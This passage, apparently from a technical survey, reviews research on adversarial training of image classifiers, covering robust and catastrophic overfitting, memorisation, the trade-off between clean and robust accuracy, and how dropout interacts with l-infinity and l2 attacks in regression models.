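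The clearest example is single-step FGSM training. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, accuracy under twenty-step PGD fell from 44.36% after the 20th epoch to zero after the 21st. To see what had happened to the attack, they applied the perturbations from each epoch to a separate PGD-trained network. From the 21st epoch on, the FGSM perturbations did about as little damage as random noise. When they adapted the attack's step size and starting point during training to raise the loss, robustness fell much less.

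This sudden failure of single-step training is called *catastrophic overfitting*, and weak attacks explain it well. Li and colleagues extend the explanation to PGD training, where they saw a slower decline, from 47.43% at epoch 30 to 31.71% at epoch 200. They note that the stronger training attack led to the smaller decline. When they trained with five-step attacks, the gap in loss between five-step and twenty-step attacks kept growing.

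Rice and colleagues give good reasons to treat catastrophic overfitting and robust overfitting separately. A stronger attack on the training images can reveal catastrophic overfitting, because the network is not robust even on those images. Robust overfitting occurs under the same attack used in training and does not show up on the training images. They also found that using a smaller step in FGSM training prevented the sudden collapse, but robust test error still rose from 53.7% to 59.8%.

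Another check is whether a short attack misses more after robust accuracy declines than before. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks against attacks of 10 and 1,000 steps. At the best epoch, accuracy was 52.64% under the shorter attack and 51.22% under the longer one. At the end of training, it was 44.92% and 42.74%. The shorter attack therefore overstated robustness by 1.4 points at the best epoch and 2.2 points at the end, an increase of less than one point, while robust accuracy fell by about eight. The comparison uses test images, so it doesn't rule out weaker attacks on the training images, but it makes it unlikely that weak attacks are the main cause of the decline.

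*Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) also attributes robust overfitting to weak attacks, but in a different sense. In its experiments, robust overfitting disappeared when low-loss attacked images were removed from training, but not when high-loss ones were. The paper suggests that some attacked images become too easy as the network grows more robust, and that continuing to train on them does harm. *Exploring Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, a doctoral thesis, likewise concludes that insufficient attacks contribute to robust overfitting.

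However, a low loss does not show that the attack failed to find the worst perturbation. If a network has memorised an image and everything within ε of it, even a perfect attack will produce a low loss. So this experiment is compatible with ordinary overfitting and gives no reason to think that the network lacks capacity.

### Memorising attacked images

Dong and colleagues tested capacity directly by giving every CIFAR-10 training image a random label. Random labels have no pattern to learn, so a network can only get them right by memorising them. A wide residual network trained with TRADES reached nearly 100% accuracy on both clean and attacked training images.

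PGD training of the same network with random labels failed to converge, although TRADES had succeeded. A network can therefore fail to fit attacked images even when it has enough capacity. Dong and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable gradients, because a small change in the weights can change the worst perturbation and therefore the direction of the next update. PGD training did fit the random labels when they started with the loss on clean images and gradually shifted to the loss on attacked ones.

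Memorisation may also explain why clean accuracy holds up while robust accuracy falls. Li and Li describe a classifier that works as follows:

f(x) = yᵢ if x is within ε of a training image xᵢ, and f_clean(x) otherwise

Here yᵢ is the correct label of xᵢ, and f_clean is an ordinary classifier, accurate but vulnerable to attack. As long as images of different classes are more than 2ε apart, f classifies every attacked training image correctly. On new images it is as accurate as f_clean and just as vulnerable. Li and Li prove that, with N training images of D pixels each, a network can approximate f with the parameters of f_clean plus a number roughly proportional to N·D. In the worst case, a classifier that is robust on new images needs a number of parameters that grows exponentially with D. Memorising the training images may therefore lower the training loss with far fewer parameters than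 learning to be robust on new ones.

Real networks are less extreme and keep 40% to 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images. Li and Li also show that training can lead to such a solution, though only for a simplified two-layer network and artificial data. In a simulation with 20 training examples, the network first learned part of the real signal and then memorised the noise in each example. It ended with 100% accuracy on attacked training examples, 98.5% on clean test examples and 17.5% on attacked test examples.

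It is less clear which images cause the overfitting, but Dong and colleagues blame hard ones. The standard training target assigns all the probability to one class, but some images lie close to a decision boundary, and their attacked versions arguably deserve a less confident answer. The network eventually memorises the confident label. As evidence, they found that two independently trained networks ranked the training images similarly by difficulty (rank correlation 0.85). They then penalised predictions that differed from a running average of the network's earlier predictions for the same image. In PGD training on CIFAR-10, this raised final accuracy under AutoAttack from 41.84% to 49.62% and reduced the drop from the best epoch from 5.90 points to 0.97.

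This account seems to conflict with the 2022 experiment, in which removing high-loss images did not prevent robust overfitting. The two could be compatible, because an image that is hard at first has a low loss once the network has memorised it, so removing low-loss images late in training would remove many memorised ones. As far as the published results show, neither experiment tests this directly.

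Zhang, Backes and Zhang (2023), in *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization*, point to overconfidence as a cause of overfitting. They found that the final network in a training run classified attacked training images correctly far more consistently than the most robust network from the same run. Training on attacks that leave the network less certain made it more robust on test images. I would expect any network that has memorised its training set to be confident about it, so overconfidence may be as much a symptom of overfitting as a cause.

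The attacked images may also become harder to learn from as training continues. *On robust overfitting* describes an experiment that used networks from several stages of adversarial training to perturb the data, then trained new networks on each perturbed dataset in the ordinary way. Once robust overfitting had set in, data perturbed by later networks produced new networks that generalised worse and worse. This could help explain why long adversarial training does more harm than long ordinary training, where the images do not change in response to the weights.

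### When dropout has something to correct

Dropout has the most overfitting to correct in a wide network that trains for a long time on a dataset the size of CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. Such a network fits nearly all of its attacked training images but misclassifies about half of the attacked test images. Dropout has less overfitting to correct in a narrow network, or a small one with a large β, and may reduce accuracy on images that the network already fits poorly.

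The size of ε affects both overfitting and underfitting. Dong and colleagues saw no robust overfitting when ε was small. Yang and colleagues used an ε of only 0.005 on Restricted ImageNet, and the robust gap after PGD training was 8 points instead of 50, though the dataset differs too, so ε may not be the whole reason. A very large ε can make the training images too hard to fit, as it may have done for the small MNIST networks.

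How to interpret a gain from dropout depends on training length. Rice and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with TRADES and saw no late fall in robustness on a 100-epoch schedule, but they did see one on a 200-epoch schedule. If an experiment compares only the final networks after long training, dropout could gain several points just by delaying this decline, and stopping earlier might have gained as much. A large robust gap remains even at the best epoch, but it is less clear how much of it any regulariser can close.

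More training data should leave less overfitting to correct, though the evidence is mixed. Rice and colleagues saw no severe robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 when they added 500,000 images with machine-generated labels, but their ImageNet networks still overfit despite a much larger training set.

Even a network that clearly overfits may not benefit from dropout. Dong and colleagues trained networks with TRADES on both true and random labels, using several combinations of data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as crops and flips), weight decay and dropout. None had much effect on the networks' ability to memorise attacked images.

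## Must a robust classifier lose accuracy on clean inputs?

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, and whether dropout can help depends on why. On some data, no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust, so a regulariser can at best trade some of one for the other. On other data such a classifier exists, but training fails to find it because the network generalises badly from a limited training set. Better regularisation might then recover some of the lost accuracy.

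A network can memorise its training images whether or not a better classifier exists. The large generalisation gaps of adversarially trained networks therefore don't show whether a robust classifier must lose accuracy on clean inputs.

### When accuracy depends on fragile features

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known example of an unavoidable trade-off. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features. One reliable feature, x₁, equals y with probability p = 0.95 and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

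Suppose d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. A single weak feature has the right sign about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so it has the right sign about 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses this average is more accurate than one that uses x₁, which is right 95% of the time.

An attacker with ε = 0.06 can hardly affect x₁, which is either 1 or −1. But shifting every weak feature by 0.06 moves each one's mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, so their average has the wrong sign about 99.9% of the time.

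Combining the features more cleverly does not solve the problem. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if ε is at least 2η, any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, this bound is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%.

This is because an attacked input with label +1 and a correct x₁ looks exactly like a clean input with label −1 and an incorrect x₁. In both, x₁ is +1 and the weak features centre on −0.03. If the classifier predicts +1, it is right about the attacked input and wrong about the clean one. Such attacked inputs are 19 times as common as the matching clean ones, because x₁ is correct 95% of the time and incorrect 5% of the time. The classifier therefore loses at least one point of clean accuracy for every 19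 points of robust accuracy it gains. More training data would not change this. The best compromise for a defender is to rely on x₁ alone, which gives 95% accuracy with or without the attack. Adversarial training of a linear classifier finds this solution.

Tsipras and colleagues found a similar effect in linear classifiers on MNIST. Ordinary training gave some weight even to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, whereas adversarial training gave them none. Ordinary training also produced a robust classifier when it was restricted to the better-correlated pixels. Adding the weaker pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness.

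In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) trained toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. Thirty features had values of up to 6, and the other 70 were weak, with values of up to 0.2. Elimadi tested four settings for how often the features were zero. Networks trained on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs dropped exactly the 70 weak features in all four settings, while ordinary training kept all 100 features in two of them.

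The set-up nearly guarantees this result. The attack could change an input by about five times the size of a weak feature or more, so the network had little chance of reconstructing those features under attack. The experiment does show the proposed mechanism at work, but it does not measure any loss of clean accuracy, because the networks had no labels to predict. If image networks discard useful features for the same reason, a regulariser cannot restore them without also restoring the vulnerability.

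### Splitting up the robust error

The split of the robust error behind TRADES holds for every classifier:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

The last term covers correct answers that an attack can flip. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with inputs that are numbers between 0 and 1. They cut this range into intervals of length ε and label them alternately negative and positive. Two classifiers then have the following errors:

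| Classifier | Clean error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the true label | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always answers "positive" | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Under attack, a classifier that labels every clean input correctly fails completely here, and one whose output does not depend on the input does better. This trade-off arises because the true label changes within ε of every input. On other data, both terms of the equation could be zero, so the equation alone does not force a trade-off.

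Gradient methods cannot minimise error counts directly, so TRADES uses smooth upper bounds on both terms. In this example, a very small β leads to the classifier that follows the true labels, and a very large β leads to the one that always gives the same answer.

### Are image classes far enough apart?

Both examples need classes that overlap or nearly touch, and Yang and colleagues argue that the classes in image datasets do neither. They call data *r-separated* if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. The distance between two images is the largest difference in any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. They measured the smallest distances between images with different labels:

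| Dataset | A test image and a training image | Two training images | Usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. On CIFAR-10, even the closest two training images from different classes differ by 0.212, or 54 of the 255 brightness steps, in at least one pixel value. An attack can change each image's pixel values by at most 8 steps, so it cannot make the two images identical.

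Yang and colleagues then prove that r-separated data always allow a classifier that is perfectly accurate and robust to any change of up to r. For each class i, let dist(x, i) be the distance from x to the nearest member of that class, and define

fᵢ(x) = dist(x, i) / r

The classifier picks the class with the smallest fᵢ(x). The proof has three steps:

1. An image x from class y is at distance 0 from its own class, so f_y(x) = 0. Every other class is at least 2r away, so its value is at least 2. The classifier is therefore right about every clean image.
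2. Suppose an attacker moves x to x′, at most r away. By the triangle inequality, the distance to each class changes by at most r, so each fᵢ changes by at most 1.
3. The correct class now has a value of at most 1, and every other class has a value of at least 1. The classifier therefore still picks the correct class. (A tie is possible only if the attack uses the full radius and the classes are exactly 2r apart.)

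If the separation of 0.212 held for every possible CIFAR-10 image, r would be 0.106, more than three times the usual ε of 0.031. An image attacked with that ε would be at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from any other.

The functions fᵢ are also smooth, with a *local Lipschitz constant* (a bound on how fast a function's output can change near a given input) of 1/r. Robust training seems to make networks smoother. Yang and colleagues estimated that the constant around CIFAR-10 test images averaged 426 for ordinary training, 26 for PGD training and 13 for TRADES with β = 6. But this smoothness was not enough to preserve clean accuracy, since both robust networks were about ten points less accurate on clean test images than the ordinary one. Raising β from 3 to 6 lowered the constant from 22 to 13 and also lowered clean accuracy by a point.

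### A good classifier may exist but be hard to find

The classifier in the proof requires the distance from x to every image that could belong to a class. A programmer has only the training images, and using those instead gives a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training image and can get new images wrong. The theorem does not guarantee that gradient training on 50,000 images will find anything better.

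The measured distances are also weaker evidence about the whole distribution than they seem, because two random inputs with thousands of features nearly always differ a lot in at least one. Suppose someone drew 60,000 inputs from the example of Tsipras and colleagues, with the 10,000 weak features described above. Any two of them would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, while ε is only 0.06. The sample would easily pass the separation test, even though the trade-off in that distribution is unavoidable.

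Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution. They object to the example because its normal distributions have unlimited range, so its classes are not r-separated. They also note that its bound applies only when ε is at least the distance between the class means, whereas the usual ε is far smaller than the separation between real images. The two distances are not quite comparable, because one is between averages and the other is between individual images.

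They trained networks with access to the test images to show that ordinary network designs can represent a classifier that is both robust and accurate. Accuracy was at least 99.99% on clean images and 99.90% under attack on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. They acknowledge that this access is an unfair advantage and claim only that such networks exist. The result shows that the networks have enough capacity, but it is weak evidence about the trade-off. Dong and colleagues showed that a large network can fit attacked images even when the labels are random, so the test-set experiment could have succeeded even if the trade-off on new images were unavoidable.

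Human vision may be a better reason to believe that a robust and accurate classifier exists. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, note that the usual perturbations are too small for people to notice, so a person is already such a classifier. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this argument, replying that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile features that people ignore. If so, human vision shows that a classifier can be robust and fairly accurate, but not that it can match the best clean accuracy.

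Recent theory gives different answers for different data. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) studies two-class problems and classifiers that can take any shape. It proves that, under some conditions on the data, the decision boundary of the most robust classifier lies within a constant times √ε of the boundary of the most accurate one, or within a constant times ε if the most accurate classifier's boundary is smooth. A small ε therefore moves the boundary only a little. However, *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that for a simplified kind of transformer and normally distributed classes, adversarial training loses a fixed amount of clean accuracy even with unlimited data, except in a special case. Normal distributions overlap,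 so this result does not contradict the theorem about separated classes.

Morris and colleagues also prove a version of their theorem for limited data, but it needs at least about ε^(−1.5d) training examples, where d is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072 and ε = 0.031, that number has nearly 7,000 digits. Real training may need far less data than the proof does, but the guarantee does not cover a dataset of 50,000 images.

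### Robustness needs more data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a simpler model to show why robust classifiers are harder to learn. Each class is a normal distribution in d dimensions, with mean θ for label +1 and −θ for label −1. The coordinates of θ are typically about 1 in size, and the noise in each coordinate is on the order of d^(1/4). The learner flips the signs of the examples with label −1, averages them all and uses the result as its weights. A single training example is enough for 99% clean accuracy, because most of the noise cancels out when the classifier multiplies each coordinate by its weight and adds up the d products.

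Under attack, the noise no longer cancels out. For a clean input with label +1, the classifier's total is about d. After n training examples, the noise in each weight is about d^(1/4)/√n. As in logistic regression, the attacker can lower the total by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is roughly

ε · d · d^(1/4) / √n

as long as noise dominates the weights. For this to be less than d, n has to be more than about ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, the expected robust error is close to 50%. With enough data, though, the weights approach θ, and the classifier is both accurate and robust for small ε. The problem in this model is a shortage of data rather than an unavoidable trade-off.

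The amount of data needed for robustness also depends on the type of data and the classifier. In another of their models, every feature is either +1 or −1, much as MNIST pixels are nearly black or white. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But if the classifier first rounds each feature to +1 or −1, the rounding undoes any small perturbation, and a single example is again enough.

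These results are about robust accuracy, but Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) show in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* that a shortage of data can make adversarial training lower clean accuracy as well. In their example, the correct output is the input rounded to the nearest whole number, so its graph is a staircase. Most inputs are already whole numbers, and a straight line fits those perfectly. Ordinary training on a few examples finds the line. Adversarial training also requires the right output slightly to either side of each example, so the model fits a flat step there and can make large errors where it has no examples. With 40 examples, adversarial training gave a poor fit, but with 25,000 it had a lower error than ordinary training. The learning problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor solution, and the poor fit is due only to the lack of data.

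The evidence from real images is less consistent. Raghunathan and colleagues trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 and found that the difference in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as the subset grew. They suggest that enough data would eliminate it. Tsipras and colleagues found nearly the opposite: adversarial training helped clean accuracy when examples were few, especially on MNIST, and hurt it when they were many. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the disagreement on MNIST to a different initialisation that made their training work better. Neither trend can be safely extrapolated to datasets far larger than CIFAR-10.

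Adding data is a more direct test. *Robust self-training* uses an ordinary classifier to label extra images, then trains adversarially on all the images. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that it improved both clean and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training, whatever the number of labelled images. At least part of the usual loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 must therefore be avoidable, though the experiment does not show that all of it is.

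In *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) attribute the loss of clean accuracy to the training target. They report that methods without extra data still typically lose more than 10 points. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, four adversarial training methods mostly failed on the same images, and up to 40% of attacked images were misclassified by all four. They conclude that requiring the same label for an image and its attacked copy is too strict. Their method adds a dummy class for each real one, such as a second "cat" class for attacked cats, and converts dummy predictions back to real classes at the end. However, the shared failures could come from the training set and network design that the four methods had in common, and the classifier must still give an image and its attacked copy the same label after the conversion. If the method improves both clean and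 robust accuracy, as they report, that is further evidence that some of the loss is avoidable.

### Correct examples that make things worse

Extra training examples can lower accuracy even when their labels are correct. Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) explain this with an example of linear regression on three features, given here with simpler numbers. Suppose the correct output is x₁ + x₃, so the true weights are (1, 0, 1). The only training example is (0, 0, 1), with output 1. Many sets of weights fit it, and the learner chooses the smallest, (0, 0, 1).

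If we add the example (1, 1, 0), also correctly labelled, with output 1, the smallest weights that fit both examples are (½, ½, 1). The weight on x₁ has improved, but the weight on x₂, which was right, is now off by ½. If x₁ has a variance of 1 and x₂ has a variance of 9, the average squared error rises from 1 to ¼ · 1 + ¼ · 9 = 2.5.

The true weights fit both examples perfectly, so accuracy and robustness do not conflict here. The harm comes from the learner's bias toward small weights, which gives x₁ and x₂ equal weight even though the same mistake in x₂'s weight adds nine times as much to the error as one in x₁'s. One more suitable example would fix this by determining all three weights. Penalising the squared weight on x₂ nine times as heavily as the others would also help. The weights would then be (0.9, 0.1, 1), and the error would fall to 0.1 with the same two examples.

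Dropout adds no data, but it changes which of the many well-fitting solutions training tends to find. It could therefore reduce this kind of accuracy loss if those solutions suit the data better than the ones training would find without dropout.

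## What does theory predict when dropout is added?

In linear regression, theory gives the exact effects of dropout and of an attack on the training loss. Dropout adds a penalty on squared weights, and an ℓ∞ attack adds one on absolute weights. Both penalties usually push the weights towards zero, but when several features carry the same information, dropout can make a model easier to attack.

### Two penalties in linear regression

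A linear regression predicts w·x, the sum of each feature xⱼ times its weight wⱼ, and training minimises the squared difference from the correct output y. With dropout on the inputs, feature j contributes wⱼxⱼ/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p and nothing otherwise. The average contribution is still wⱼxⱼ, but it now has a variance of p/(1 − p) · xⱼ²wⱼ². The program draws the mask for each feature independently, so the variances add up. The squared error, averaged over all masks, is therefore

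(y − w·x)² + p/(1 − p) · Σⱼ xⱼ²wⱼ²

Wager, Wang and Liang (2013) point out in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* that this is a form of ridge regression, which penalises squared weights. Unlike standard ridge regression, dropout scales the penalty on each weight by the size of its feature.

The ℓ∞ attack works as it did on the 3s and 7s. Changing every feature by ε, in the direction given by the sign of its weight, moves the prediction by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The attacker can move the prediction up or down and chooses whichever increases the error, so the worst-case squared error is

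(|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖₁)²

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) uses this formula to compare adversarial training with older methods. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) gives the same formula for other kinds of attack, with a different norm of the weights for each. An ℓ2 attack, which limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, moves the prediction by ε‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

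### When dropout makes a model easier to attack

Suppose the correct output is 1 and several sets of weights produce it exactly. The table compares three of them, with ε = 0.1 for both attacks. It lists the dropout penalty as Σ xⱼ²wⱼ², without the factor p/(1 − p).

| Features used | Weight on each | Dropout penalty | Shift under ℓ∞ attack | Shift under ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of size 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
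| Four of size 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Four of size 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The dropout penalty depends only on how much each feature contributes to the output. Four contributions of 0.25 have a quarter of the penalty of a single contribution of 1. But a smaller feature needs a larger weight to make the same contribution, and an ℓ∞ attack can change small features by as much as large ones. Replacing one feature of size 1 with four of size 0.5, each contributing 0.25, therefore cuts the dropout penalty by three quarters but doubles the damage from the attack.

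When the features are all the same size, spreading the output across them does no harm and halves the damage from an ℓ2 attack. If deep networks behave similarly, dropout should help more against ℓ2 attacks than ℓ∞ attacks.

When a model trains with both dropout and attacks, the outcome depends on the drop rate. Suppose that the attack targets the full model and the weight update then uses a random mask. Ignoring the slight effect of the attack on the dropout penalty, the training loss is

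(|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖₁)² + p/(1 − p) · Σⱼ xⱼ²wⱼ²

With drop rate p, the loss is 0.01 + p/(1 − p) for the single feature and 0.04 + 0.25 · p/(1 − p) for the four small ones. At any drop rate above about 4%, the four small features have the lower loss, although they are more fragile. The attack increases the loss more when the model already makes errors. If the correct output were 1.5, so that both models missed by 0.5, the four small features would have the lower loss only above about 15%, which is still below many common drop rates.

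The effect is much larger in the example that Tsipras and colleagues used to show an unavoidable trade-off. The example has one reliable feature and 10,000 weak ones. A weight of 1 on the reliable feature gives an output of 1 or −1. A weight of 1/300 on every weak feature gives an output of the same average size, with a dropout penalty of about 0.11 instead of 1. But an attack with ε = 0.06 moves the output by 0.06 when the model uses the reliable feature and by 2 when it uses the weak ones, which is enough to turn 1 into −1. Dropout therefore pushes this model towards the weak features, which adversarial training removes.

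Ribeiro and colleagues found that ℓ∞ adversarial training behaves much like the Lasso, a regression method that penalises ‖w‖₁ and sets many weights to exactly zero. On data from 442 diabetes patients with ten measurements each, the two methods gave almost the same weights as regularisation strength varied. Adding dropout to ℓ∞ adversarial training is therefore roughly like adding a ridge penalty to the Lasso. Statisticians combine these two penalties in a method called the elastic net, partly because the Lasso tends to pick one of several correlated features rather arbitrarily. Spreading the weights can therefore help, but it also makes the model less robust to ℓ∞ attacks.

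### When dropout helps

When the features are uncorrelated in the training data, no feature can stand in for another, so dropout shrinks the weights without spreading them. It multiplies each weight from ordinary regression by exactly 1 − p, which follows from the closed-form solution in *Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal* (Blanchet, Kang and colleagues, 2020). ‖w‖₁ shrinks by the same factor, so an attack does less damage, but the model's outputs also become smaller and may be wrong.

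Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the model has overfitted. Suppose the true output is x₁, and all features are independent standard normal variables. Ordinary regression has given x₁ the correct weight of 1 but, because the training labels are noisy, has also given each of 100 irrelevant features a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. Dropout with p = 0.5 halves every weight. The table compares this model with one that has learned the correct weights, with ε = 0.1 and errors measured against the true output.

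| Model | Clean squared error, without and with dropout | Attacked squared error, without and with dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitted | 1.00, 0.50 | 4.0, 1.4 |
| Correct weights | 0, 0.25 | 0.01, 0.29 |

Dropout improves both errors of the overfitted model because halving the irrelevant weights helps more than halving the useful one hurts. It makes both errors worse for the model with the correct weights, even though ‖w‖₁ falls from 1 to 0.5. Smaller weights alone therefore do not make a model more robust in any useful sense, since a model with all its weights at zero would be immune to every attack but would always predict zero.

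These weights come from ordinary regression, whereas adversarial training already includes a penalty. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that this penalty does not always prevent overfitting. When there are more features than training examples and ε is below a certain threshold, the best adversarially trained model is the one with the smallest ‖w‖₁ among those that fit every clean training output exactly, including any noise. Dropout would then have some overfitting to correct. When ε is large enough, the optimal weights are all zero, so dropout cannot shrink them further.

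### Rare features and confident predictions

Wager and colleagues extended the analysis from linear regression to other models, including logistic regression. There the dropout penalty is no longer exact, but for n training examples it is approximately

½ · p/(1 − p) · Σᵢ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) Σⱼ xᵢⱼ²wⱼ²

Here xᵢⱼ is feature j of example i, and qᵢ is the predicted probability of one of the two classes. The penalty does not depend on the correct labels. The approximation is usually good, though it tends to be too high when qᵢ is near ½ and too low for very confident predictions.

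They call dropout *adaptive* because the penalty on a weight depends on the data. A feature adds nothing to the penalty in examples where its value is zero, so a feature that is usually zero can have a large weight and incur little penalty. To test this, they simulated data in which 50 useful features were each active only 4% of the time and 1,000 useless features were always active. With 75 training examples, dropout reached 73% accuracy on test examples that had an active useful feature, compared with 66% for an ordinary penalty on squared weights. Over all test examples, the gap was smaller, with accuracies of 55% and 53%.

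The same property is a weakness against an attacker, who can change a feature even when its value is zero. In linear regression, a weight of 3 on a feature that equals 1 in 4% of examples and 0 in the rest has the same average dropout penalty as a weight of 0.6 on a feature that always equals 1. With ε = 0.1, an attacker can move the prediction on *every* input by 0.3 using the rare feature, but by only 0.06 using the common one. In MNIST images, pixels near the edge are nearly always zero, like the rare feature here.

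The factor qᵢ(1 − qᵢ) is 0.25 for a probability of 50%, 0.09 for 90% and about 0.01 for 99%. The penalty therefore weakens as the model becomes more confident, provided the weights do not grow too much. This is a slight concern for adversarial training because Dong and colleagues reduced robust overfitting by discouraging confident predictions on hard images. However, dropout also penalises the large weights that high confidence usually requires, so it is hard to tell from the formula whether confidence would rise or fall.

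### Random corruption is not an ℓ∞ attack

Blanchet and colleagues prove that, for linear regression, logistic regression and similar models, dropout is the best response to a certain kind of adversary, though not necessarily to one that crafts adversarial examples. Their adversary multiplies each feature by its own random factor. Each factor must lie between 0 and 1/(1 − p), average 1, and be independent of the other factors and the data. Within these limits, the adversary chooses the factors' distributions to maximise the model's average loss. The loss is highest under dropout noise, where every factor is either 0 or 1/(1 − p).

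The proof requires a convex loss, one whose graph curves upward. Suppose p = 0.5, so the factor lies between 0 and 2. Suppose also that a model with a single feature predicts the correct output of 1 when the factor is 1. The squared error for a factor of ξ is then (1 − ξ)². The average error is 0 if the factor is always 1, 1/3 if it is spread evenly between 0 and 2, and 1 if it is always either 0 or 2. A convex curve lies below the straight line between its endpoints, so moving probability to the two ends never lowers the average error.

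It follows that the training loss with dropout is an upper limit on the model's loss under any corruption of this kind. But an ℓ∞ attacker is very different:

- The attacker looks at the image and the weights before choosing the changes, and can make all of them push the prediction the same way, whereas independent random changes mostly cancel out.
- The attacker can add ε to a feature that is zero, while multiplying zero by any factor leaves it at zero.
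- Dropout can erase a bright pixel completely, which is a far larger change than an ℓ∞ attack normally allows.

Neither kind of corruption includes the other, so the theorem does not guarantee robust accuracy. It does not guarantee clean accuracy on new data either, because new examples are generally not rescaled copies of the training examples, as Blanchet and colleagues acknowledge.

For neural networks, they prove the result only for dropout on the last hidden layer. For dropout on the inputs, they give an informal argument based on small perturbations. They also suggest a drop rate proportional to 1/√n for n training examples, so that the training loss seldom understates the true loss. Quadrupling the data therefore halves the recommended drop rate. This fits Srivastava and colleagues' earlier finding that dropout helps less when data are plentiful, although the rule does not aim for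 the lowest test error, with or without attacks.

### Regularisation can lower robust error without any noise

The overfitted model above learned from noisy labels, but regularisation can improve robustness even when the labels are perfect. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) proves this for ridge regression with normally distributed features. The proof applies to ℓ2 attacks that never change the true output, in the limit where the numbers of features and examples grow in proportion.

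With more features than examples, many sets of weights fit the training data exactly, and the smallest of them has two kinds of error. Its weights are too small in the direction of the true weights, and they also have a component at right angles to it, which responds to changes that should not affect the output. If a is the size of the first error and b the size of the second, the clean error is a² + b², and the robust error is

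a² + (1 + ε²)b² + √( (8ε²/π) · b² · (a² + b²) )

The ridge penalty increases a and reduces b. Both contribute equally to clean error, and without noise, clean error is lowest with no penalty. The attacker exploits only b, so some penalty reduces robust error.

The gain in robustness from a ridge penalty can be small. With twice as many features as examples and ε = 0.4, the formula gives a robust error of 0.766 without a penalty and 0.746 with a ridge penalty of 0.2. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1. The penalty also raises the clean error from 0.500 to 0.517.

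The theorem does not cover dropout, but its result should also apply there. All the features have the same variance, so for a large training set, dropping inputs at rate p is almost the same as adding a ridge penalty of p/(1 − p). A penalty of 0.2 corresponds to a drop rate of about 17%. In this model, dropout should make ordinary regression slightly more robust to ℓ2 attacks and slightly less accurate on clean data.

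A further theorem, closer to adversarial training in practice, covers logistic regression trained against ℓ∞ attacks when only one feature determines the label. A ridge penalty again lowers the robust error, and in simulations it also lowers the clean error. Stopping training early has a similar effect. The improvement persists when the training attacks cannot change the true label, so label noise from the attacks cannot be the cause.

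This is surprising after the example of the four small features, because a ridge penalty normally spreads weights out. Donhauser and colleagues suggest an explanation, supported by simulations but not proved. Without a penalty, the classifier ends up maximising its safety margin on the *worst* training example. In high dimensions, this requires many small weights fitted to individual examples, which makes ‖w‖₁ large. With a penalty, the classifier does better by improving its *average* margin, which it can do mostly with the one useful feature, so the weights become more concentrated.

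Dropout might help in the same way by making the training data harder to fit exactly. Donhauser and colleagues found that even flipping some training labels at random could lower the robust error of an unpenalised classifier, though a well-chosen ridge penalty always did better than no penalty. But this theorem does not automatically apply to dropout, because the dropout penalty for logistic regression, unlike a ridge penalty, fades as predictions become confident.

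### Exact fits and large weights

Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, prove a more general result that applies to every regression method, not just linear ones, as long as the true function is reasonably smooth. They show that a method that fits every noisy training output exactly can still learn at the best possible rate without attacks, but not under attack.

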